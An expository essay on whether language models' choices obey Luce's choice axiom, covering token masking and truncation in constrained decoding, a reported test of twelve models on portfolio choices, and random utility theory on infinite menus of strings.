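Taraldsen (2019), in *Conditional probability in Rényi spaces*, notes that Rényi wanted to include unbounded measures, whose total can be infinite. For example, if every whole number has a weight of 1, the weights have an infinite sum, so they give no overall probability distribution. Given the set {1, 2, 3}, each number in it still has a probability of one third, and the conditional probabilities for all such finite sets are consistent with one another.

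When the set of alternatives is finite, Luce weights can always be scaled to sum to one. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues compare finding these weights to finding a prior, or initial distribution, that explains a given set of posteriors, the distributions that result from learning different facts. Game theorists face the same problem when they ask whether several players' beliefs could have come from one shared prior. Such a prior may not exist, so whether Luce's axiom holds for separately observed menus is an empirical question. A researcher who conditions a string distribution starts with the prior and computes the posteriors from it, so the prior always explains them.

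Conditioning is not itself a test, but Luce's remark helps describe one. It would take a language model's free distribution as the candidate prior, compute posteriors for smaller menus, and check whether the model's actual choices from those menus match. If truncation has given every answer on a smaller menu a free probability of zero, the posterior is zero divided by zero, and the free distribution implies nothing about choices from that menu.

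### Can different prompts serve as different menus?

An experimenter can shorten a diner's menu by crossing out the pasta. The obvious counterpart for a language model is a second prompt that names the options, such as "Should I visit Lyon or Lille?" If "Lyon" is three times as likely as "Lille" among answers to the open-ended prompt, Luce's rule predicts that the model will choose Lyon 75% of the time on the second prompt. This prediction is not trivial, because the actual percentage could easily be different.

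Strictly speaking, though, both prompts offer the same menu, because softmax gives every finite string a positive probability after either of them. The model can still answer "Nice" to the second question. A stochastic choice function depends only on the alternative and the menu, so if the menu is the set of all possible strings, "Nice" should have the same probability after both prompts. A useful model will not behave that way. The researcher therefore has to define the menu by what the prompt permits and check that the model keeps to it. Dropping the answers that recommend Nice makes little difference if they are one in a hundred, but if they are one in five, it is doubtful that the model was choosing from {Lyon, Lille}.

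The prompt also affects every logit, so a new prompt may change both which cities are available and how the model scores Lyon. If a researcher allows each prompt its own weights, Luce's rule fits any results, by the same two-line proof as before. The rule can be tested only if the researcher assumes that the weights stay the same across prompts.

Changing the temperature between menus can produce an apparent violation, and so can other changes in conditions. The deadline model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues gives each experimental condition t its own choice probabilities,

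p_t(a, A) = exp(u(a)/λ(t) + α(a)) / (sum of exp(u(b)/λ(t) + α(b)) over all b in A).

Here u(a) is the fixed utility of a, α(a) is an initial bias towards it, and λ(t) is the amount of noise. The index t can stand for a deadline or for any other difference in how an experimenter collected the data. Luce's axiom holds across menus within each condition. If there is no initial bias and the odds of Lyon against Lille are three to one when λ is 1, they are nine to one when λ is 0.5. Comparing menus across the two conditions would show a violation of IIA.

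A difference in noise has its own testable consequence. Without initial biases, halving the noise squares all the odds, so odds of 2.5 to one for Paris against Lille would become 6.25 to one. If the odds for Lyon and Paris change in some other pattern, a difference in noise alone cannot explain the result. Testing this requires a second menu with at least three of the answers.

Two prompts can test Luce's axiom only if they differ in nothing but the set of permitted answers. The model version, sampling settings, hidden instructions and any earlier conversation must stay the same. The purpose of the question must too, because a user who asks about Lyon or Lille for a weekend with small children has changed what makes a city a good answer. The researcher must also count answers the same way for both prompts, either by exact wording or by city. Luce calculated that a reliable test of constant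 odds would take several thousand observations. A program can collect that many from a model, so sample size is less of an obstacle than it is with people.

The effect of mentioning an option is the hardest thing to hold constant. The open question names no city, while "Lyon or Lille?" names two, in a particular order. A control prompt can help measure this effect. For example, "A friend has just come back from Lille. Which French city should I visit?" mentions Lille but leaves every city on the menu. If this prompt changes the odds of Lyon against Lille as much as the two-city question does, the change is poor evidence against Luce's axiom. The same doubt applies to Buchanan and Foster's finding that the odds shifted when they added a third, inferior option, because the addition changed the text of the question as well as the menu.

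A restaurant menu also names its dishes, and a diner who orders soup because the word "soup" is tempting is still choosing from the menu. The analogy is fair for two prompts that both list their options, since they differ little except in the list. But comparing those prompts leaves out the free distribution. To include it, the researcher has to compare a prompt that lists nothing with one that lists the options, or keep the same prompt and restrict what the model can write.

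## How can the model be offered a smaller menu?

A researcher can get a language model to choose from fewer answers by changing either the program that draws its tokens or the prompt. The program can forbid tokens that lead outside a list of permitted answers, and may also drop unlikely tokens automatically. The prompt can name the options. Each method also changes the relative odds of the remaining answers, but for a different reason. Only a new prompt gives new evidence of how the model responds to the options offered.

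### Masking forbidden tokens

In masking, before the model draws each token, a program checks which tokens could still lead to a permitted answer, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Companies use masking to make models write valid JSON, a common format for structured data. The same method could restrict a model to answering "Lyon" or "Lille".

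Rescaling keeps the odds between permitted tokens the same, so each token step obeys IIA, but complete strings may not. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that each of the eight possible strings has a probability of 1/8. Suppose the researcher permits only strings with exactly one 1.

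| String | Free sampling | Conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Conditioning divides each string's probability of 1/8 by the total of 3/8, so each string gets 1/3. Masking permits both digits at the start, so half of all generated strings begin with 1. Only 00 can follow that 1, so 100 has probability 1/2. After an opening 0, the next digit can be either 0 or 1 and the last is forced, so 001 and 010 each have probability 1/4. Masking therefore violates IIA, because it changes the odds of 100 against 001 from one to one on the full menu to two to one on the short menu.

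Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula. Let the allowed mass at a step be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens there. Then

masked probability of a string = free probability / (product of the allowed masses along the string).

For 001 the allowed masses are 1, 1 and 1/2, which gives (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4. For 100 they are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which gives (1/8)/(1/4) = 1/2. Conditioning divides the probability of every permitted string by the same number, so their relative odds don't change. Masking gives the biggest boost to the strings along which it removed the most probability.

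The distortion can be much larger with a real model. Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, asked a model to complete a line of code that computes the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. The model's most likely choice, at 57.44%, was `matrix_rank`, a function that version no longer has. The correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, had 19.21%, and an unrelated function, `matrix_power`, had 0.20%. Masking out functions that don't exist raised `matrix_power` to 57.70% but `linalg.matrix_rank` only to 20.12%.

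The problem began with the token "matrix", which had a probability of 60.46%. The mask allowed it because some existing functions start that way. After "matrix_", the model gave "rank" a probability of 99.59%, but the mask removed "rank", so nearly all the probability went to "power". The odds of the correct function against `matrix_power` fell from about 96:1 to about 1:3.

### Correcting the mask

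To reproduce conditioning, the program has to look ahead. Let h(x) be the chance that free sampling, continuing from the text x, ends in a permitted answer. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that the correct probability of the next token v after the text x is

P(v given x) × h(x followed by v) / h(x).

The formula multiplies each token's probability by the chance that its continuation ends validly, then divides by h(x) so that the results add up to one. In the three-digit example, an opening 0 leads to a permitted string with probability 1/2, and an opening 1 with probability 1/4. Multiplying each by the digit's own probability, 1/2, gives 1/4 and 1/8, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. The string 100 then gets 1/3, and the other two permitted strings also get 1/3 each.

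Alpay and Senturk also show that, at a given step, a plain mask matches conditioning exactly if and only if h is the same for every permitted token. Masking is therefore harmless when the model is about equally likely to finish properly whichever permitted token comes next.

Computing h exactly means summing over all possible continuations, which is usually infeasible. Rejection sampling avoids this calculation by discarding forbidden answers, but if one answer in a million is permitted, each success takes about a million attempts. Dang and colleagues instead extend several drafts in parallel and repeatedly reweight and copy them. The results approach the conditional distribution as the number of drafts grows. Li and colleagues' program can go back and change an earlier token when most of the probability after it turns out to be on forbidden text.

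Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trained a small model to estimate h from the candidate token and from records that masking software already keeps about its position in the grammar. They trained it on 1,000 free completions per grammar, each labelled valid or invalid. On 14 small grammars, the corrected distribution was on average four to five times closer to the conditional distribution than plain masking's was, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The simplest version that used all this information took 2.52 seconds per answer, compared with 2.97 for masking alone.

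Masking can also fail to produce an answer. The mask permits an opening brace in a JSON object whenever a closing brace could follow later, so a program may keep opening braces until it reaches its length limit. Dang and colleagues prevent this by banning tokens from which no permitted answer fits within the limit. This stricter mask doesn't remove the distortion. In the three-digit example, every permitted string already fits, so it still gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

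### What a masked answer can show about choice

Correcting the mask doesn't make for a better test of Luce's axiom, because a perfect correction amounts to conditioning, which satisfies the axiom by construction. Plain masking can break the axiom, but this isn't evidence about how the model responds to a shorter menu either. The network receives the same prompt and preceding text with or without the mask, so it computes the same logits. Anyone who knew all the free next-token probabilities could calculate the masked ones without running the experiment.

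The masked program's own choices still fit a random utility model. The program can be treated as making all its random draws in advance, adding Gumbel noise to the log-probability of every token after every possible beginning. This fixes a ranking of all strings, in which two strings are ordered by the totals of the first tokens at which they differ, with the higher total ranked first. Masked sampling returns the highest-ranked permitted string, and the ranking does not depend on which strings are permitted. Removing strings therefore never lowers the probability of a string that remains. Luce's formula fails because strings with a shared beginning also share some of their noise.

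Masking is sometimes more sensible than conditioning. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Lyon" 30% of the time and with "Lille" 10% of the time. It stops right after "Lyon" one time in ten and right after "Lille" half the time, and otherwise goes on to explain its choice. The bare replies "Lyon" and "Lille" then have free probabilities of 0.03 and 0.05, so conditioning on these two strings gives Lyon 37.5%. Masking gives Lyon 75%, because it compares only the openings and then forces the reply to end. A researcher interested in cities would probably prefer 75%, because conditioning lowers Lyon's share just because the model explains that choice more often.

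### Truncating unlikely tokens

Many programs drop unlikely tokens even when nobody has forbidden them. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens at each step. Nucleus (top-p) truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. These methods shorten the menu, but the researcher doesn't choose which answers they remove.

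Suppose a model answers with a single token, and the probabilities are 0.60 for "Lyon", 0.35 for "Paris" and 0.05 for "Lille". With a threshold of 0.9, the nucleus consists of Lyon and Paris, whose total is 0.95, and Lille gets probability zero. Now the researcher bans Lyon. The two remaining probabilities rescale to 0.875 for Paris and 0.125 for Lille. Paris alone falls short of 0.9, so Lille is back on the menu, at 0.125. (This assumes that the program masks first. If it truncated first, only Paris would be left.)

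No set of Luce weights can produce this pattern. If Lille has a positive weight, it must have a positive probability of being chosen from the three-city menu, and if its weight is zero, it can never be chosen over Paris.

Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, extend Luce's rule to cover such cases. Their example is Alice, who likes wine better than beer and beer better than soda. Offered wine or beer, she sometimes takes the beer. Offered beer or soda, she sometimes takes the soda. Offered wine or soda, she never takes the soda. In the general version of their model, each alternative a has a positive weight u(a), and each menu A has a subset c(A) of alternatives that get considered. The choice probabilities are

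P(a, A) = u(a) / (sum of u(b) over all b in c(A)) if a is in c(A), and zero otherwise.

In the nucleus example, the weights are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The set c(A) contains Lyon and Paris when all three cities are available, and Paris and Lille when Lyon is removed. Lille's weight is 0.05 in both cases, although it has no chance of being picked in the first.

The general model allows any rule for forming c(A), but the odds between two alternatives must be the same in every menu A where c(A) includes both. Echenique and Saito prove that choice data fit the model if and only if they satisfy a condition they call Cyclical Independence, which is the same requirement as the General Product Rule of Alós-Ferrer and Mihm. Truncated token choices satisfy this condition if the logits stay fixed.

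Echenique and Saito also study a narrower version, in which an alternative drops out only if another alternative on the menu dominates it, as wine dominates soda and Lyon dominates Lille in the nucleus example. But nucleus truncation does not always work this way. If the probabilities are instead 0.89 for Lyon, 0.06 for Paris and 0.05 for Lille, then on the menu {Lyon, Paris} Lyon's share is 0.89/0.95, or about 0.94, so Lyon fills the nucleus by itself and Paris gets zero. Adding Lille lowers Lyon's share to 0.89, which is below the threshold. Paris then enters the nucleus and gets 0.06/0.95, or about 0.06, while Lille gets zero. This cannot happen in a random utility model with menu-independent draws, where adding an option never raises the probability of an old one.

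Top-k truncation departs from the dominance version in another way. With k = 2, it keeps both cities in every pair, so no city dominates another, but it removes the least likely city when all three are available. A third method, min-p truncation, fits the dominance version. It keeps every token that is at least, say, a tenth as likely as the most likely one. This matches Echenique and Saito's most specific version, in which one alternative dominates another whenever its weight is more than a fixed multiple of the other's.

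All this concerns single tokens. For longer answers, truncation changes the odds between complete strings just as masking does, and Reddy and colleagues' formula applies with the mass that survives truncation in place of the allowed mass. If truncation removes a tenth of the probability at each of an answer's 20 steps, and nothing along a rival answer, the odds shift toward the first answer by a factor of 1/0.9^20, or about eight. Truncation is therefore best switched off before testing a choice axiom.

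### Listing the options in the prompt

Listing the permitted answers in the prompt changes the context as well as the menu, which makes the result harder to interpret. The result is still informative because it can't be calculated from the model's distribution over unrestricted answers.

Context also affects how much a mask distorts a model's answers. Reddy and colleagues first had a model write a free draft of its answer, then had it produce masked JSON with the draft in view. The draft made the model more likely to choose permitted tokens, so the mask had to change less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of answers that were both valid and correct rose from 15.24% to 39.0% for a model with one billion parameters. Listing the options in the prompt could similarly reduce the distortion, and a mask could then remove the few answers that still fall outside the list.

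Buchanan and Foster compared prompts that list two options with prompts that list three. In June 2026, they tested twelve models without extended reasoning. Seven were open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and anyone can inspect their logits. The other five were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, released in 2024.

Each prompt asked the model to choose between two annual financial portfolios and to reply with A or B only. One might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation represents risk, since it measures how widely returns vary. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and the next token counted as the choice. Because the answer is one token, masking and conditioning would give identical results here, and the odds between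 A and B do not depend on how a longer reply would have continued.

For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the exact logits of the labels. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, they presented each menu repeatedly, usually 20 to 50 times, and counted the answers. For many of the tests on Google's model, they used the probabilities Google returns. They used a temperature of 1 and no truncation. They also presented menus with the labels swapped and averaged the two results to remove any bias towards a label or position.

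They then computed several indices, each of which equals 1 when a model meets the condition perfectly. Three of them bear on menus:

- **Completeness** is P(A) + P(B), the probability that the next token is one of the permitted labels.
- **Reflexivity** is 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)), measured on menus where A and B describe the same portfolio.
- **IIA** is 2 / (1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log-odds of A against B when the prompt gains an option C with a lower return and a higher risk than both.

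| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
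| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

### Leaks, labels and a useless third option

In economics, completeness normally means that a chooser can compare any two alternatives. Buchanan and Foster's index instead measures how much probability a model gives to the labels on the menu. A score of 0.758 means that Llama 3.1 (70B) gave about a quarter of the probability to other tokens. It may still have been able to rank the portfolios. Some models tend to put an asterisk before an answer for emphasis, and the index counts the asterisk as a failure even if "A" would have come next. The index would also give a perfect 1 to a model that picked A or B at random.

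The index is still useful for checking whether the model keeps to the menu, which the prompt alone can't enforce. When the leak is a quarter, the odds between A and B describe only the remaining three quarters. Replies that begin with an asterisk might split differently between A and B.

Nine of the twelve models score below 0.1 on reflexivity, and a score of 0.1 on a single menu means picking one of two identical portfolios 95% of the time. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, since the portfolios are the same, but their follow-up on the seven open-weight models suggests that the effect extends to portfolios that differ. They swapped the positions of the two portfolios and checked whether the model still favoured the same position. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against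 risk, and in 42% of pairs that the model should have valued about equally.

If a third option changes the odds by a factor r, the IIA index is 2/(1 + r). Under Luce's rule, r should be 1. The highest index in the table, 0.920, corresponds to a change in the odds of about 17%. An index of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of three, and Gemma 4's 0.122 to a factor of about 15. These conversions are rough because the table shows averages over many menus.

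Some of the shortfall may come from the index itself. Chance differences between samples count as violations, so a model with constant odds would still score below 1 if the researcher estimated those odds from 50 answers per menu. This sampling error affects the OpenAI and Anthropic models but not the open-weight ones. The index also depends on how decisive a model is. Doubling all its logits squares the factor by which its odds change between menus, which would lower an index of 0.5 to 0.2. Gemma 4 responds most steeply to differences in return and has the lowest IIA score, while Llama 3.1 (8B) responds least and has the highest. The pattern isn't consistent, however, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also responds steeply and scores 0.802.

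Across the twelve models in the table, the scores for label bias and IIA have a correlation of only about 0.24. Gemma 2 treats identical portfolios fairly evenly but does badly on IIA, and Gemini does the reverse. The table therefore gives little support to Buchanan and Foster's description of the two scores as strongly related, or to their suggestion that the bias towards certain labels also causes the IIA failures.

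### Sensitivity to wording or no preference?

One reply to these results is that the models do have preferences and that the failures only show that their answers are sensitive to wording. The prompt with three options has an extra line, an extra label and a different instruction.

The reply is correct that a listed menu affects a language model only through the text of the prompt. That leaves open whether the odds changed because the text offers another option or because of incidental features such as its length and layout.

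There is good evidence that the models rank portfolios in a fairly stable way. Whenever one portfolio was better on both return and risk, all twelve models gave it the higher probability. Preferences rarely went in circles: the share of consistent triples was at least 0.957 for eleven models and 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Buchanan and Foster also fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

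where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent, and β measures aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to about 0.011 for Ministral 3. Offered a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 35%, Qwen's estimate favours the riskier portfolio and Ministral's the safer one.

A fine-tuning experiment gives the reply its strongest support. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose between pairs of portfolios according to a utility function with β = 0.0001. The trained model followed this function almost perfectly (R² = 0.9997), but its IIA score was only 0.355. A model can therefore have a precise, known preference over pairs and still fail the IIA test badly. When Buchanan and Foster added training against changes in the odds and against label bias, the score rose to 0.948,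 so the failure isn't inherent in this kind of network.

However, wording can also change the preference that the researcher is trying to measure. Buchanan and Foster repeated the tests on the open-weight models with the same portfolios but two other phrasings of the prompt. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Llama 3.1 (8B), β was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with a neutral rewording and 0.0002 with a compact table. In the choice between returns of 5% and 12%, Llama leans toward the safer portfolio with the original prompt and the riskier one with the compact table. It is therefore hard to say that Llama has a single underlying attitude to risk.

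Reasoning before answering does not reliably help. When four of the open-weight models explained themselves first, the estimated bias towards a position grew for all of them. For Llama 3.1 (8B), it went from odds of about 1.2:1 to about 14:1.

The IIA failures are thus good evidence against the claim that a single set of Luce weights holds across both prompts, but much weaker evidence that the models have no preferences. The index can't show whether they have any, since it measures how far the odds moved and not whether the favourite changed. A control prompt could describe the inferior portfolio C in the same words but say that it is closed to new investors, much like the control that mentions Lille without narrowing the menu. If the odds of A against B then stayed at their two-option level, the violation of Luce's axiom would be much harder to dismiss.

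## Do the theorems hold when the menu is infinite?

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' version of Luce's theorem allows infinitely many alternatives but only finite menus, and *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) follows the same convention. The theorem therefore covers a model choosing between two portfolios listed in a prompt, or from any list of a hundred strings, but not one answering an open question by free sampling, where a single menu contains every string.

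### When Luce weights extend to the open menu

Suppose a model's choices from finite menus follow Luce's rule with weights v(a), and the axiom also links those menus to the full menu X, which is infinite. The odds between any two strings are then the same in X as in the finite menus, so P(a, X) = c × v(a) for some constant c. Since the probabilities in X must add up to one,

c × (sum of v(a) over all a in X) = 1.

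Luce weights extend to a countably infinite menu if and only if their sum is finite. Each answer's probability is its weight times a constant c, and the probabilities must add up to 1. If the sum of the weights is finite, c is one divided by that sum, and Luce's formula works as before. If the sum is infinite, no c works, because a positive c makes the total infinite and c = 0 makes it zero.

For the request "Name a positive whole number", the weight of the number n could be either 1/n² or 1/n. The table gives the probability of the answer "1" in each case as the menu grows.

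| Largest number on the menu | Weights 1/n² | Weights 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.645 | 0.341 |
| 1,000 | 0.608 | 0.134 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.608 | 0.069 |
| No limit | 0.608 | No distribution exists |

The weights 1/n² add up to about 1.645, while the weights 1/n have an infinite sum, even though the first million add up to only about 14.4. Both give well-defined choice probabilities on any finite menu. The model chooses "1" over "2" at odds of four to one with the first weights and two to one with the second. No finite experiment could show whether a model's weights have a finite sum, because finitely many finite menus involve only finitely many weights.

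The same weights show how string-level temperature can fail above 1. At temperature 2, the weight 1/n² becomes 1/n, and the distribution disappears.

For their sum to be finite, the weights on strings must fall quickly with length, because the number of strings grows exponentially. With 50,000 ordinary tokens, there are 50,000 times as many strings of eleven tokens as of ten. If each extra token multiplied a string's weight by the same factor, that factor would have to be below 1/50,000. A tight language model's string probabilities can serve as weights because they add up to one.

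### Gumbel noise on infinitely many options

The random utility version leads to the same condition. Give each option a the utility log v(a) plus an independent Gumbel draw. As in the finite case, each utility stays below x with probability exp(−v(a)e^(−x)), and multiplying over all the options gives the chance that none of them exceeds x:

exp(−V e^(−x)), where V is the sum of all the weights.

If V is infinite, this chance is zero for every x, so the utilities have no upper bound and no option has the highest utility. This can happen even if most options have very low fixed utilities, because there are enough of them for some to get enormous draws.

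If V is finite, the chance that no utility exceeds x approaches one as x grows, so the utilities have a finite upper bound. The highest utility again has a Gumbel distribution, shifted by log V, as Maddison, Tarlow and Minka (2014) note for finite menus in *A\* Sampling*. With weights 1/n², the chance that any utility exceeds 5 is about 1.1%. With weights 1/n, that chance is about 9% for the first million options and 100% for the whole list.

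A finite upper bound does not guarantee a winner. The numbers 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on are all below 1, but none of them is the largest. The missing step is the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, which Driver (2008) proves in *Math 180C (Introduction to Probability) Notes*. If the probabilities of infinitely many events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen.

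Here there is one event for each option a, that its utility exceeds x. Each event has probability 1 − exp(−v(a)e^(−x)), which is at most v(a)e^(−x), so the probabilities sum to at most V e^(−x). Therefore, with probability 1, only finitely many options have utilities above x, and this holds for all whole-number values of x at once. Some whole number lies below the utility of the first option on the list. Only finitely many options have utilities above that number, and the first option is one of them, so the best of these options is the best on the entire menu. Ties have probability zero because the Gumbel distribution is continuous.

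The chance that a wins is then v(a)/V, by the same calculation as for a finite menu.

A computer can carry out such a choice without making infinitely many draws. In Maddison and colleagues' construction, it first draws the highest utility and the option that has it. It then splits the remaining options into two groups and draws the best of each, with their utilities capped at the winner's. It can repeat this within each group any number of times, but the winner is fixed at the first step.

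That first step needs a finite V, and *A Poisson process model for Monte Carlo* (2016) includes this requirement in its definition. The definition that Maddison and colleagues use also permits infinite totals, but then only some subsets have a best option. With weights 1/n, for example, there is no best option among all whole numbers, but there is one among the perfect squares, whose weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.645. So a menu can be infinite as long as its total weight is finite.

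### Utilities and paraphrases

If we read the logarithm of a string's probability as its utility, the utilities have no lower bound, so there is no worst string. At most 1/p strings can have a probability of p or more, because the probabilities would otherwise add up to more than one. So at most e^10 (about 22,000) strings can have a utility of −10 or higher, and the infinitely many others have lower utilities.

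This rules out some natural definitions of utility. Suppose a reader graded every string from 1 to 10 for quality, and we used the grade as the fixed part of utility. Every string would then have a weight of at least e, so the sum of the weights would be infinite. On an open menu, a utility that enters Luce's rule directly must fall towards minus infinity along any infinite list of distinct strings, even if the strings are equally good.

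The same recommendation can be worded in infinitely many ways, such as "I'd go to Nice", "I'd really go to Nice", "I'd really, really go to Nice" and so on. If every wording had the same positive probability p, the total for any more than 1/p of them would exceed one. They can't all have probability zero either, because softmax gives every finite string a positive probability. The principle "same meaning, same probability" therefore can't hold exactly for a language model's individual replies. The recommendation as a whole can still have an ordinary probability. For example, its wordings could have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, halving each time, which add up to 0.4.

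A weaker principle would require the model to choose evenly only when a prompt offers two of these wordings, much as Buchanan and Foster's reflexivity index requires for two identical portfolios. A model could satisfy this for every pair. But it could not also obey Luce's axiom on all menus, including the open question, because all the wordings would then have equal weights and their sum would be infinite.

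One mathematical option is to weaken the definition of probability. Under ordinary, countably additive probability, the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens, even when the list of events is infinite. *Random Non-Expected Utility* uses finitely additive probability over preferences, which requires this only for finitely many events. Under that weaker rule, every wording of the recommendation could have probability zero while the recommendation itself had probability 0.4. This doesn't describe a tight language model, which almost surely stops at a particular string that has positive probability.

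### Testing random utility without Gumbel noise

Luce's rule is only one kind of random utility model. A more general question is whether any distribution over rankings, with any correlations between the options, could have produced a set of choice probabilities. The Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference answers it. Take any finite sequence of menus A1, …, An, with repetitions allowed, and one option from each, x1, …, xn. The axiom requires that

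P(x1, A1) + … + P(xn, An) ≤ the largest number of these choices that a single ranking would make.

For example, a ranking can agree with at most two of these three choices: Lyon over Paris, Paris over Nice and Nice over Lyon. The three probabilities can therefore add up to at most 2. A model that made each choice 75% of the time would reach 2.25 and break the axiom.

Nucleus truncation also violates it. In the earlier example, adding Lille to {Lyon, Paris} raised the probability of Paris from zero to about 0.06. No ranking puts Lyon above Paris and also puts Paris first among the three, so the probabilities of choosing Lyon from the pair and Paris from the three can add up to at most 1, but here they add up to about 1.06.

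Random utility implies the axiom because the left side is the average number of these choices that match a randomly drawn ranking, and this average can't exceed the maximum over all rankings. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter proved the converse for finitely many options. Stoye (2019) gives a short geometric proof in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*. Each ranking corresponds to a list of zeros and ones that marks the top-ranked option in each menu, and random utility produces exactly the weighted averages of these lists. If the observed probabilities were not such an average, a flat boundary would separate them from all the averages, but the axiom's inequalities rule out every such boundary.

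*To Infinity and Beyond* (Gonczarowski, Kominers and Shorrer, 2020) extends the theorem to any infinite set of options. It uses the compactness theorem of propositional logic, under which an infinite set of finitely long statements is consistent if every finite subset of it is consistent.

Their statements describe the unknown distribution over rankings. For every ranking of finitely many options, such as Lyon above Paris above Nice, and every degree of rounding, a statement gives the ranking's rounded probability. Other statements require these probabilities to remain consistent when another option is added and to match the observed choices. Any finite set of statements mentions only finitely many options, so McFadden and Richter's theorem supplies a distribution that satisfies them. By compactness, a single assignment then satisfies all the statements. As the rounding gets finer, the rounded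 values converge to exact probabilities for every finite list, and Kolmogorov's extension theorem combines these into a probability measure over rankings of the whole set.

That measure is countably additive. However, every menu in the data must be finite, because the statement about a menu covers every ordering of its options and would be infinite for an infinite menu.

The restriction matters because a ranking of infinitely many options need not have a top option. Suppose someone always picks the largest number from any finite menu of whole numbers. A single ranking explains all these choices, but it has no top option because there is no largest whole number. Similarly, independent random draws with equal Luce weights define a countably additive measure over rankings, but almost every ranking they produce has no top option.

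By countable additivity, the probability that a string ranks first among all strings is the limit of its choice probability as finite menus grow to include every string. Random utility extends to the open menu only if these limits add up to one. Any missing probability belongs to rankings with no top string, much as the missing probability of a model that isn't tight belongs to endless strings. If the nth string has weight 1/n, every limit is zero, so all the probability is missing.

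### Choosing from a continuum

Strings are countable, since we can list them by length and then alphabetically. Economists also study choices from a continuum, such as how many hours to work or where to live. Independent Gumbel draws fail on a continuum, even a short interval. If every point gets its own draw and the fixed utilities are bounded, infinitely many points have weights above some positive number, so the highest utility is infinite.

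Dagsvik (1993), in *Discrete and continuous choice, max-stable processes and independence from irrelevant attributes*, avoids this by making only a random, countable set of options available. Each option has observable or hidden attributes t and a taste term ε, and its utility is u(t) + ε. The options form a Poisson process, which scatters points independently with a given average density. Their density is proportional to G(dt) × e^(−ε)dε, where G describes how common the attributes are. There are infinitely many options, but the expected number with a taste term above any fixed level is finite.

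The chance that the chosen option falls in a set B, when the available attributes are restricted to a larger set D, is

(integral of e^u(t) G(dt) over B) / (integral of e^u(t) G(dt) over D).

This is Luce's rule with integrals in place of sums, and the odds between two sets don't depend on D. The integral over all attributes must be finite, just as the weights of strings must have a finite sum. Dagsvik also assumes that people ignore options whose utility is below some threshold. If the integral is finite, the number of options above the threshold is almost surely finite, so people choose from a finite but random shortlist even when the menu is infinite.

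The formula also separates how attractive an option is from how common it is. Suppose part-time jobs have an e^u of 3 and full-time jobs an e^u of 1. If half of the available jobs are part-time, a worker chooses a part-time job with probability 0.75. If only a tenth are, the probability drops to 0.25, although the worker's preferences are the same. For text, infinitely many paraphrases could then have equal utility, and G would account for their different probabilities. But a free distribution shows only the product of the two factors. Dagsvik suggests estimating G for houses from separate statistics on what is available, but the equivalent for sentences is less clear.

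Resnick and Roy (1991), in *Random USC Functions, Max-Stable Processes and Continuous Choice*, keep the whole continuum but link the utilities of nearby options. They assume that the options form a compact space, such as an interval with both endpoints, and that the random utility function is upper semicontinuous, so the utility at a point is at least as high as any limit of utilities at points approaching it. A function that rises towards 1 and then drops to 0 at the endpoint violates this condition and has no maximum. Together, the two assumptions guarantee a maximum. The choice probability of a set is the chance that it contains a maximising option.

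A third approach starts from finite menus and lets them grow. Malmberg and Hössjer (2012), in *Argmax over Continuous Indices of Random Variables*, study offers at different locations, where each offer's value is a fixed amount for its location plus exponential noise. As the number of offers n increases, the best offer's value grows without bound, roughly like log n, but the distribution of its location converges to Dagsvik's formula. They prove that this limiting distribution is countably additive. The limit exists because the share of offers in each region approaches a fixed probability distribution. A growing menu of equally weighted whole numbers has no such limit, because each new number extends the menu further.

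### Does a length limit remove the problem?

Operators cap the length of replies, so the menu a model faces in practice is finite, and Luce's theorem applies to it without modification. Every sum of weights is finite, every set of random utilities has a maximum, and there is a least likely string.

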